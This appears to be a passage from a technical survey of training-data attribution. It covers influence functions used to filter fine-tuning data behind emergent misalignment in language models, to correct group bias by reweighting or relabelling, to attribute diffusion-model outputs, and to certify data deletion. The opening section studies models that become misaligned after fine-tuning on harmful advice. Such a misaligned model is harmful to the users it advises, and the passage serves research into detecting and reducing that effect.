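| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
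| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores were informative across their whole range. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a model on each group separately. Training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. Low-influence advice was still harmful, and a model trained only on it also became misaligned, but less often.

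Another experiment shows that relevant training examples are not always influential. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing data according to EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing it according to WildGuard, because some bad advice has little effect on the model.

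Gradient similarity worked almost as well as EK-FAC here. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Jaburi and colleagues had often seen the same in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution* (2025). The curvature correction mattered more in the GPT-2 experiments on pretraining. Paulo and colleagues also found that scores from one model could guide filtering for another, but each model's own scores worked best.

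Filtering has been much less successful on broad datasets. Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested it on the general fine-tuning data for OLMo models. The behaviours studied included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, removing the examples picked out by attribution methods, including EK-FAC, had no more effect than removing random ones.

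The most likely explanation is redundancy in the training data. Even in the narrow career-advice dataset, removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered misalignment by only 5 points. In a general dataset, a habit such as bold formatting may appear in a large share of the examples, so removing some would leave many others to learn from. The model may also have already picked up the habit in pretraining.

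### Pooling scores over regions of a corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, but averaging can reduce the noise. If each document's score has an independent random error, the average over 10,000 documents has an error only a hundredth as large. Matlin and colleagues averaged scores to study which kinds of text support social reasoning in OLMo 3. They needed a model with a public training corpus because, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* explains, the method works only if researchers can confirm which documents the model trained on.

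They divided the corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 regions such as "literature in question-and-answer form", and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. They used TrackStar to score every sampled document against four multiple-choice tests, then averaged the scores in each region. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two test knowledge, one of social science and one of science, technology and mathematics.

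SocialIQA was the exception. The 576 regions' scores for the other three tests correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86, but with the scores for SocialIQA at no more than 0.22. Technical documentation was the most helpful format for the other three tests, while SocialIQA depended more on literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer forums. Social-science knowledge therefore resembled scientific knowledge more than it resembled social reasoning.

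The region with the most positive influence on SocialIQA was the odd category of literature in the format of customer support. Its average influence was 16 standard deviations above the mean of all regions for SocialIQA, but 7.3 below the mean for social-science knowledge. Its documents contain a lot of dialogue, which fits the general pattern. They also average only 245 words, while the full sample averages about 1,850 tokens per document. TrackStar's usual normalisation may favour such short texts. Averaging over the region's documents would not remove that bias, so document length may explain part of the region's extreme scores in both directions.

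To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn selected documents. For each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the documents with the highest influence on a test against unlearning random documents from the same topic, and repeated this with three seeds. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the influential documents:

| Test | Median extra loss, percentage points | 95% interval |
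|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science, technology and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores identified useful documents for SocialIQA, but there is little or no evidence that they did for the other tests. For ARC-Challenge, the influential documents mattered slightly less than random ones. The experiments therefore support the map of which regions contribute to which ability only for social reasoning. Matlin and colleagues report that the selective effect of unlearning also held on two other open models trained on different corpora, but that the maps differed.

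A region's average also doesn't reflect how much text it contains. The largest region in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample includes roughly the same number of documents from each. A small region can have a high average and still contribute little to what the model learned, so the averages are more useful for deciding what kind of text to add than for explaining where the existing ability came from. The project also required a lot of computation, about 37,000 hours on H200 GPUs.

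### Images that depend on no single source

Attribution has an additional use with image generators, because artists want to know whether a generated picture derives from their work. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears.

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a method that makes the model unlearn a generated image, then finds the training images whose loss changes most. This reverses the usual calculation, and it works because the influence formula is symmetric. Unlearning a query q moves the parameters by a small multiple of H⁻¹∇L(q), so the loss on a training image z changes in proportion to ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(q), which equals z's influence on q up to a constant factor. After a single round of unlearning, the method needs only the loss on each training image, not its gradient.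 The results were checked by retraining from scratch without the influential images.

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, asked whether any single source matters to a generated image. For each generated image, they determined what the model would have produced without one training image, one photographed person or one artist's entire work, while keeping the random noise and any prompt the same. They repeated this for every image, person or artist in the training set and recorded the largest change. If even the largest change is small, the generated image doesn't depend on any single source.

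Training a new model to leave out each image would be impractical, so Dai and Gifford built each generator as an ensemble of separate diffusion models whose outputs are averaged. If there are four component models and each image is used to train two of them, there are six possible pairs, so six images can each have their own. Switching off components 1 and 2 removes the influence of the image assigned to that pair. Every other image was used to train component 3 or 4, so the ensemble keeps something from all of them. With 20 components and 10 per image, there are 184,756 combinations, more than the number of images in their largest training set.

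Gifford describes this in MIT's *When AI art has no author* as the first exact method for deleting data efficiently at large scale. Unlike an influence function, it involves no approximation, because the remaining components were never trained on the deleted image. But it works only for models built this way, so nobody can apply it to an existing commercial generator.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The largest change they could cause by omitting one source fell steadily as the training set grew, whether they measured the change in pixels or with networks that compare what images depict. It also fell when each omission removed the same share of the data, about 1%, so the decline isn't only due to each source making up a smaller share of a larger set. To check that the ensembles had not caused the result, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion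 models on sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, and found the same decline.

Similarity became less reliable for attribution as training sets grew. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks produced a landscape whose closest training match was an 18th-century painting by Thomas Jones. After Dai and Gifford removed all of Jones's work, the ensemble produced almost the same landscape. With a training set of only 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the artist who made the closest match changed the picture significantly.

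The evidence is strong for sets of this size, but Dai and Gifford extrapolate when they conclude that attribution to a single source is practically impossible for today's commercial generators, some of which trained on about a billion images. Only two of the 24 ensembles tested the removal of whole artists. Large generators also sometimes produce near-copies of training images, so a particular image may still have a clear source. Dai and Gifford put the rate of near-copies at about one in a million.

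They suspect that redundancy causes the decline, because many images teach the model the same features. If so, removing one source changes little, but removing every source of a feature would change a lot. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai says that the model would not exist without the artworks. He also expects that companies accused of copyright infringement could point to unchanged outputs in their defence, but that defence depends on how much data one removes at a time.

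Both sides can also choose an attribution method that gives the answer they want. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about a language model's data and ignore negative results from others. Relying on one kind of method can also give an incomplete picture even when nobody means to mislead.

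Dai and Gifford's results don't show whether attribution works for larger groups, such as an artistic style. *GUDA* (2026) tests this on Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, fine-tuned on 60 styles with 400 images each. It estimates a style's contribution by making the model unlearn that style, and compares the result with a model fine-tuned on only the other 59. This comparison is practical for 60 styles, but the study evaluated only 16 to save computation.

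## Finding and correcting bias through the training data

A model can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about one group of people than another. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention a model for predicting reoffending that wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk at twice the rate of white defendants. The influence formula works for any quantity that varies smoothly with a model's parameters, so it can also estimate how much each training example adds to such a difference. The procedure has five steps:

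1. Choose a measure of the bias and compute it on a validation set.
2. Score every training example by how much its removal would change the measure.
3. Score every example on the overall loss as well, to see what its removal would cost.
4. Remove, reweight or relabel examples and train again, or adjust the trained parameters directly.
5. Check the bias and the accuracy on test data that played no part in the earlier steps.

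### Turning a bias into a measurable gap

For a yes-or-no classifier, demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in both groups. Equal opportunity requires the same rate only among people whose correct answer is "yes". Suppose a bank's model approves loans for 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the demographic parity gap is 15 percentage points. If 50 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women would repay, and the model approves 45 of those men and 36 of those women, it approves 90% of good borrowers in both groups, so the equal opportunity gap is zero.

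Equal opportunity and demographic parity can conflict. *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) uses Adult, a census dataset in which 31.2% of men but only 11.3% of women have a high income. A model that predicted everyone's income perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity but have a demographic parity gap of 19.9 points, so someone has to decide which gap matters before computing any influence scores.

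Approval rates change in jumps, as one person after another crosses the model's threshold, so their derivative is of no use. For equal opportunity, Li and Liu replace the rates with average losses on the validation set:

F(θ) = | average loss on group 1 − average loss on group 2 |.

Both averages cover only people whose label is "yes". For demographic parity, F is the difference between the groups' average predictions. Putting F in place of the query's loss in the influence formula gives

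gap score = (1/n) ∇F(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A negative gap score marks a training example whose removal should narrow the gap.

For example, suppose the test points (1, 1) and (2, 2) in the four-point line fit stand for two groups. The fitted line has a loss of 0.355 on the first and 1.418 on the second, so the gap is 1.064. The mislabelled training point, (4, 0), has a gap score of −0.336, while each correct point has a score of +0.112. Removing (4, 0) and refitting closes the gap completely. As before, the formula identifies the right point but underestimates the effect of removing it.

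### Weighing the gap against accuracy

Narrowing a gap can make the model worse overall. Suppose the scores for three training examples are as follows:

| Example removed | Change in the gap | Change in overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| B | −0.003 | 0 |
| C | −0.001 | −0.002 |

Removing A narrows the gap most but raises the overall loss. Removing B narrows the gap almost as much without raising the overall loss, and removing C lowers that loss by as much as removing A raises it.

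Li and Liu search for the best combination by reducing the weights of examples instead of simply keeping or deleting them. Let wᵢ be the share of example i's weight to take away, so that 0 leaves the example alone and 1 deletes it. Let gᵢ be its gap score and uᵢ its influence score for the overall validation loss. The task is to choose the shares that

minimise Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢgᵢ = −F, Σ wᵢuᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1.

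The first condition closes the gap, and the second keeps the overall loss from rising. Minimising the total preserves as much of the training data as possible. Every expression is a weighted sum of the unknown shares, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently.

If the gap is 0.005, the solution for the three examples is to delete B and reduce the weights of A and C by 40% each. The gap then falls by 0.003 + 0.0016 + 0.0004 = 0.005, and the changes in loss from A and C cancel out. Without C there would be no solution, because nothing would offset the increase in loss from reducing A's weight, and deleting B alone closes only 0.003 of the gap. When there is no solution, Li and Liu cap the total weight removed and narrow the gap as far as the cap allows.

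They also prove that some reduction in weights will nearly always narrow the gap without raising the overall loss, as long as the influence approximation holds. The proof requires the training gradients to cover every direction in parameter space, and the gradients of the gap and the overall loss not to be parallel. Some mix of increased and reduced weights then moves the parameters in a suitable direction. The training gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so taking the same share of weight from every example leaves the parameters unchanged. Taking a large enough share turns every increase into a reduction, so reductions alone are enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement, or one that carries over from the validation set to new data.

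Li and Liu tested the method on Adult and three other tabular datasets, which cover reoffending, violent crime and credit risk. They used logistic regression for all four and added two-layer neural networks for the two larger datasets, changing only the networks' last layer. In most cases, the gap narrowed while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In a few, the gap became much smaller but accuracy fell slightly. The rival methods they tested usually reduced accuracy more.

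When Li and Liu removed 250 examples at a time, the predicted effects still correlated well with the actual ones, but the errors were larger than for single examples, as in other tests of removing groups. They dealt with this by tuning the target on the validation set. For equal opportunity on Adult, the best target was a predicted reduction of only half the gap, which suggests that the formula underestimated the combined effect.

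*IFFair* (2025) also reweights examples to reduce differences in influence between groups. In tests on seven datasets, it balanced fairness and accuracy better than earlier ways of adjusting the training data.

### Tracing stereotypes in word vectors to documents

Bias can also appear in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) looked for the documents that lead an embedding to associate science with men and the arts with women.

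They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test. For each science or arts word, the test takes the average similarity to male words, such as "he" and "brother", and subtracts the average similarity to female words. To get the bias, it subtracts the average result for arts words from the average for science words, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the results. A bias of zero means the two averages are equal.

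GloVe, the embedding algorithm that Brunet and colleagues studied, has far too many parameters for an exact Hessian, so they treated everything except each word's main vector as fixed. The Hessian then splits into a small block for each word, with 200 rows and columns in the larger of their two embeddings. Removing a document changes only the vectors of the words that occur in it, and the measured bias depends only on the few dozen words in the test. These simplifications made it practical to score every document in 20 years of *New York Times* articles.

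To check the scores, they removed sets of documents and trained new embeddings with several random seeds. They used sets because the variation between seeds would have hidden the effect of a single document. Predicted and actual changes in bias agreed closely, with r² of at least 0.985 for both corpora and both biases they tested. Of 40 sets chosen by influence, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. The sets chosen by influence came from the extremes of the ranking, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate for typical documents, most of which had almost no predicted effect.

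A small number of documents had a large effect on the bias. In a corpus of simplified Wikipedia articles, removing the 10 most influential documents cut the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for 10 documents chosen by a simpler method based on word counts. In the *New York Times* corpus, removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias.

The results also carried over to word2vec, a different embedding algorithm. Removing the 10,000 articles (less than 1% of the corpus) that contributed most to the bias in GloVe reduced the bias in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. The embeddings did no worse on a standard test of analogies.

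A reader could see why many of the influential articles affected the bias. A list of new members of a scientific academy, almost all of them men, increased it, while an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy reduced it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so a search for those words would have missed them.

But a large share of these articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so removing a few articles can change it substantially. Part of the drop in measured bias may therefore come from a few rare words, with little change in how the embedding represents men and women elsewhere. Brunet and colleagues also found changes in the expected direction with a second measure of gender bias, but it used the same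 words.

### Raising accuracy for the worst-off group

An image classifier may learn a shortcut that works for most people but fails for a minority. If most of the blond people in its training photos are women, for example, it may do badly on blond men. Researchers often measure this by worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

*Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* describes D3M, a method that uses TRAK to find the training examples that most increase the difference in performance between groups. D3M then removes these examples and retrains the model. It needs to remove fewer examples than balancing the data, which discards examples from the larger groups whether or not they do harm.

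An earlier version of the work, *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024), compares the method with several others. CelebA is a set of photos of celebrities. Waterbirds shows land and water birds on backgrounds that usually match their habitat, and MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Group labels needed | CelebA, age | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
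|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M without group labels | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | – |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| DFR, which tunes the model on validation data | Validation set | 70.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 74.7 |
| GroupDRO, which trains on the worst group's loss | Training and validation sets | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

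D3M did much better than ordinary training and roughly matched the best competing methods, including GroupDRO, which requires a group label for every training example. Balanced accuracy, which stops large categories from dominating the average, also rose on all four tasks. The version without group labels, which first looks for hidden subgroups, did about as well on age but lost about 6 points on the next two tasks.

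The opposite approach trains the model more on the examples that contradict the shortcut. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) finds them by their high self-influence, which works only under certain conditions, and then fine-tunes the biased model on a small set of them. Deleting these examples as suspected label errors would make the bias worse.

### Adjusting the parameters without retraining

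Retraining a large model just to leave out a few hundred examples is expensive. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, avoid it by adding the predicted effect of the removals directly to the trained parameters:

new parameters = θ̂ + (1/n) Σ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where the sum covers the examples to leave out. In theory, leaving out every example that widens the gap should be best, because the formula simply adds up the individual effects. In practice that change is too large for the approximation. The algorithm therefore starts with the most harmful example, adds others in order, and stops when the gap on the validation set no longer shrinks.

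Their approximation of the inverse Hessian also has the wrong overall scale, so they take only the direction of the correction from the influence formula and scale it by the factor that minimises the validation gap.

The correction worked well on all three datasets. Adjusting for the 500 most influential examples reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 for predicting income on Adult, and from 0.22 to 0.01 for predicting public health insurance in California. For detecting toxic comments, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

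They also applied the method to toxicity classifiers built on BERT, comparing comments that mention Muslims with all others. They trained only a small part of each model, which keeps the influence calculation manageable:

| Part trained | Method | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Ordinary training | 58.4% | 0.246 |
| Linear classifier | Penalty on the gap during training | 57.5% | 0.185 |
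| Linear classifier | Parameter correction | 57.1% | 0.011 |
| Non-linear classifier | Ordinary training | 59.3% | 0.261 |
| Non-linear classifier | Penalty on the gap during training | 58.2% | 0.054 |
| Non-linear classifier | Parameter correction | 58.6% | 0.008 |
| Ten learned prompt tokens | Ordinary training | 58.3% | 0.234 |
| Ten learned prompt tokens | Parameter correction | 56.6% | 0.089 |

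The correction nearly eliminated the gap for the first two classifiers and lowered their balanced accuracy by about one point. However, these classifiers were already weak, since guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and a classifier that flagged almost nothing would also have a tiny gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a good toxicity detector would lose from the correction. The table also includes only one strength of the training penalty, and a stronger one might have closed more of the gap.

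### Relabelling instead of removing

Correcting a harmful example's wrong label keeps the example's other information. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, also relabel harmful examples whose labels may be right. They use "bias" to mean wrong labels or a mismatch between training and test data, and they don't compare groups of people. Their method trains a model, finds the examples whose removal should lower the loss on a small clean validation set, changes those examples' labels, and retrains.

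For a classifier with two classes, a short calculation shows why relabelling has a larger effect than removal. Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's current label. The loss on the example is −log p, and after a flip it becomes −log(1 − p). The difference between the two gradients is the original gradient multiplied by −1/(1 − p). Since a correction moves the example's weight from the old label to the new one, to first order

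effect of relabelling = effect of removal / (1 − p).

With p = 0.5, relabelling has twice the effect of removal, and with p = 0.9 it has ten times the effect. Relabelling does more because it takes away a push in the wrong direction and also adds one in the opposite direction. The factor is the same for any quantity measured, including the gap between two groups. In Li and Liu's experiments on the Adult dataset, flipping labels changed the equal opportunity loss more than reweighting did, which is consistent with this.

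With more than two classes, a label has no single opposite, so Kong and colleagues set the original class's entry to zero and spread the label over the other classes so that the loss again becomes −log(1 − p). The new entries need not add up to one, because they are chosen to improve the model rather than to describe the example correctly.

They prove that relabelling harmful examples gives a lower test loss than discarding them, and they report better results than earlier influence-based reweighting methods in experiments on ten datasets. The proof treats the examples' effects as independent and relies on the linear approximation, which is most doubtful when p is close to 1, where the predicted advantage is greatest. A label that the model predicts with 99% confidence may also be correct. In decisions about people, changing it would put a false record into the training data. Li and Liu warn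 that this could be legally questionable and give it as a reason to adjust only the weights.

Relabelling can also have a large effect on individual decisions. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used an extended influence function to look for the smallest set of training labels that must be changed to reverse a chosen prediction. For two-class models with a convex loss, changing fewer than 2% of the labels could be enough.

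Some label errors are all in the same direction. An online shop that predicts which clicks on an advert will lead to a purchase labels each click a failure until the customer buys something, which may take weeks. Recent data therefore contain many false failures but no false successes. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, correct these labels as the purchases arrive. They use the influence formula to estimate how each correction would change the model's parameters, then apply that change without retraining. On two benchmark datasets, this gave more accurate predictions than existing methods.

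Other labels are matters of opinion. *INFFEED* (Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) studied hate speech, sarcasm and similar categories on which annotators often disagree. For each example in one part of the training set, the researchers found the most influential examples in the rest and used a vote among their labels to replace the example's own label. With BERT, this raised the F1 score, averaged over classes, from 0.622 to 0.653 on one hate speech dataset and from 0.765 to 0.799 on another. But such a vote could overrule annotators from the group that the hate speech targets, and an overall F1 score wouldn't show this.

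### Rewriting the responses in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data for language models consist of instructions and written responses, so relabelling an example means rewriting its response. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of changing the same influential examples: deleting them, doubling their weight and rewriting their responses. They tested whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. The same choice between interventions arises when correcting a bias between groups, though the behaviour they tested is not such a bias.

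They used four open models with between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored each fine-tuning example with EK-FAC by its influence on 300 appropriate refusals to answer. They then changed 2.5% of the data, taken from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained each model with the examples in a fixed order. One example ranked as harmful paired a question about obscure music with a confident answer.

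Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Using larger or smaller weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when the new responses gave answers. Luo and colleagues saw the same contrast between rewriting and reweighting for refusals of unsafe requests.

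Rewriting examples adds new information to the training data, so it should have some effect whichever examples are chosen. But rewriting random examples changed the behaviour substantially less than rewriting those chosen by influence score. The scores therefore identified useful places to intervene, even though they failed to predict the effect of deleting examples or giving them extra weight, which is what they are supposed to estimate. If deleting examples fails to correct a bias in a language model, the ranking may still help in choosing which ones to rewrite.

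### Label errors concentrated in one group

Sometimes the bias comes from the labels, for instance if doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether influence scores can find such errors. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network misclassified.

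At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. The dataset had about 1,190 wrong labels among 11,791 images, so this is roughly 1,070 true detections and 42 false alarms. This is a good result for errors confined to one class, which self-influence often misses, and the correctly labelled test images probably contributed a lot to it.

The method separated wrong labels from correct ones much less clearly on chest X-rays than on digits. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative. They trained a ResNet-18 and computed influence for its last layer only. Images with changed labels still tended to have higher scores. X-rays are harder to classify, which probably explains the difference. In both experiments the changed labels were a random sample of one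 class, whereas doctors are more likely to miss faint or ambiguous cases.

### Group labels and hidden harm

Most of these methods need to know which group each person belongs to in the validation set but not in the training set, because they use group membership only to calculate the gap F. Wang, Wu and He (2022) designed *FairIF* around this advantage, since many organisations don't record attributes such as race or aren't allowed to use them in training. But if the validation set contains only 20 people from a minority group, a few unusual cases can determine the measured gap, and therefore the score of every training example.

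The measured gap can also be zero while the model still discriminates. Suppose a company has 100 qualified male and 100 qualified female applicants, but its validation data wrongly label 30 of the women as unqualified. A model that has learned the same prejudice accepts 90 of the men, 63 of the 70 women labelled qualified, and none of the other 30. The measured equal opportunity gap is zero because both acceptance rates are 90%, but the model accepts only 63% of the qualified women. Someone using influence scores to reduce this gap would see no reason to change the training data.

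Measures that compare two groups can also hide differences within a group. A model might treat men and women equally on average while doing badly on older women. To detect this, someone has to think of checking for age differences and then collect age labels.

### Who controls the scores

Influence scores depend on the trained model as well as the data, so an auditor who is given a model has to trust whoever trained it. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) studies a dishonest trainer who alters the model used for scoring. The altered scores change the weights given to training examples, which can make the final model less fair. An auditor can reduce this risk by training the scoring model independently.

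Similar problems arise when several organisations train a model together and receive credit or payment according to how much their data contributed. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant can inflate its own measured contribution without lowering the shared model's accuracy. Most honest participants then appear to have contributed less than they did.

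## Deleting data from simple models with a guarantee

Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people withdraw their data from a company. Erasing the stored records does not change a model already trained on them, and attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model. It is not entirely clear whether the laws require the company to change the model too. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) mention in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts and the models built from those data. A company may also want to remove data that are out of date, wrong or planted by an attacker.

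The examples to delete form the forget set, and the others form the retained set. Retraining from scratch on the retained set is the standard of comparison, because the resulting model does not depend on the deleted examples. But a large training run can take weeks, so retraining after every request is impractical. Editing the existing model is much faster, and for models with a convex loss, the edit can come with a proof that the result is almost indistinguishable from a retrained model.

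### From an influence estimate to a Newton step

The simplest edit adds the predicted effect of the deletions to the parameters, as Sattigeri and colleagues did to correct bias. In the four-point line fit, deleting the mislabelled point (4, 0) this way moves θ from 0.158 to 0.291. Retraining without the point gives θ = 1; the edit falls short because H still includes the deleted point's curvature.

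The one-step Newton estimate corrects this by using the retained data's Hessian. Suppose the forget set has k examples. Let Rᵣ be the average loss over the other n − k, Hᵣ its Hessian at θ̂, and θᵣ the parameters that minimise it. The slopes of Rᵣ are all zero at θᵣ, so expanding its gradient around θ̂ gives

0 = ∇Rᵣ(θᵣ) ≈ ∇Rᵣ(θ̂) + Hᵣ(θᵣ − θ̂),

and therefore θᵣ ≈ θ̂ − Hᵣ⁻¹ ∇Rᵣ(θ̂). This is one step of Newton's method on the retained loss. The gradients of all n examples sum to zero at θ̂, so the retained examples' gradients sum to minus those of the forget set. The step becomes

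Newton estimate = θ̂ + (1/(n − k)) Σ Hᵣ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where the sum covers the forget set. For the line fit, the gradient of the deleted point is 2.526, n − k is 3, and the three correct points have an average curvature of 1. The step is 2.526/3 = 0.842, which moves θ from 0.158 to exactly 1.

The result is exact because a quadratic loss has the same Hessian everywhere. In logistic regression, an example's curvature depends on the predicted probability p through the factor p(1 − p), which changes as the parameters move. Take a model with one parameter that gives every example the same probability of "yes", 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With five "yes" and five "no" labels, θ̂ is 0. Deleting three of the "no" examples gives these results:

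| Method | θ | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Influence edit | 0.600 | 64.6% |
| Newton step | 0.857 | 70.2% |
| Retraining | 0.916 | 71.4% |

The Newton step is much closer, but it uses a fixed curvature of 0.25 per example, while the true curvature falls to 0.204 by the time θ reaches 0.916.

### Certified removal

Even a small error in a model's parameters after deletion can reveal that it trained on the deleted example. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a linear model in which each feature occurs in only one training example. With a penalty on large weights, a feature's weight is exactly zero if the model never trained on its example. An edit that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings the parameters very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who sees that weight can tell that the model trained on the example.

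Guo and colleagues therefore compare probabilities instead of distances. Training has to be partly random, so that both editing and retraining could produce a range of models. A deletion method achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset, every deleted example and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have been edited or retrained. With ε = 0.1, the observer can become at most 52% sure of either after inspecting the model. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%, which is hardly any protection. A looser version of the definition adds a small number δ, roughly the probability that the bound fails.

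Retraining would bring the gradient of the loss on the retained examples to zero, but the Newton step usually leaves some gradient, whose direction can reveal something about the deleted example. In the "yes" and "no" example, the remaining gradient, summed over the seven retained examples, is −0.086.

To hide this, Guo and colleagues draw a random vector b before training, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and add bᵀθ to the summed training loss, which shifts the minimum by a random amount. An edited model with leftover gradient u is then exactly the model that retraining would have produced if the random vector had been b − u. When u is short compared with σ, b and b − u are about equally likely, so an observer can't tell which one produced the model. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, σ has to be about 4.4 times the length of u, or 0.38 in the example.

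The proof needs an upper limit on the length of u. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most one, the worst-case limit is 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Guo and colleagues also derive a limit from the actual data. In their tests, this limit was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case one but still far above the true length.

### The deletion budget

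The noise is fixed at training time, so it can hide only a limited total of leftover gradient:

budget = σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

Each deletion adds its limit on the leftover gradient to a running total. When the next deletion would push the total over the budget, the model must be retrained on the remaining data with a new random vector, and the total restarts at zero. A larger σ allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate even before any data is deleted. A stronger penalty also allows more deletions, but too strong a penalty harms accuracy. Linear regression with squared loss avoids the trade-off because its leftover gradient is always zero, so it needs no noise.

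Some deletions use more of the budget than others. When Guo and colleagues trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, the digits whose removal would change the parameters most were oddly shaped, and those whose removal would change them least were typical. A person's data is therefore hardest to delete when it is unusual.

They timed deletion and retraining in four settings:

| Task | Features for the linear model | Time per deletion | Time to retrain |
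|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | Pixels | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Scenes (LSUN) | Network trained on public images | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Film reviews (SST) | Language model trained on public text | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

On the scene dataset, which had a million training images, supporting more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%, a large loss for the ability to delete 1% of the data. Handling 10,000 requests one at a time would also take about 80 minutes. A company that could wait until the end of the day could instead retrain once in two minutes, without adding noise. The method is more useful when requests need an immediate response or retraining takes much longer.

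The certificate for the scenes and film reviews covers only the final linear model. The network that produced the scene features was trained on a billion Instagram images, and a photographer's request to delete one of those would need a different solution.

For the house numbers, the feature network was itself trained on data that people might want deleted. Guo and colleagues trained it with differential privacy, which adds enough noise during training that no single example changes the distribution of possible models by much. Such a model needs no edit after a deletion, but the noise usually makes it much less accurate. At a total ε of about 0.1, with support for ten deletions, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy. Private features with a certified linear model on top reached 71.2%, because the last layer needed much less noise and could partly compensate for the noisy features.

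### Cheaper edits and outliers

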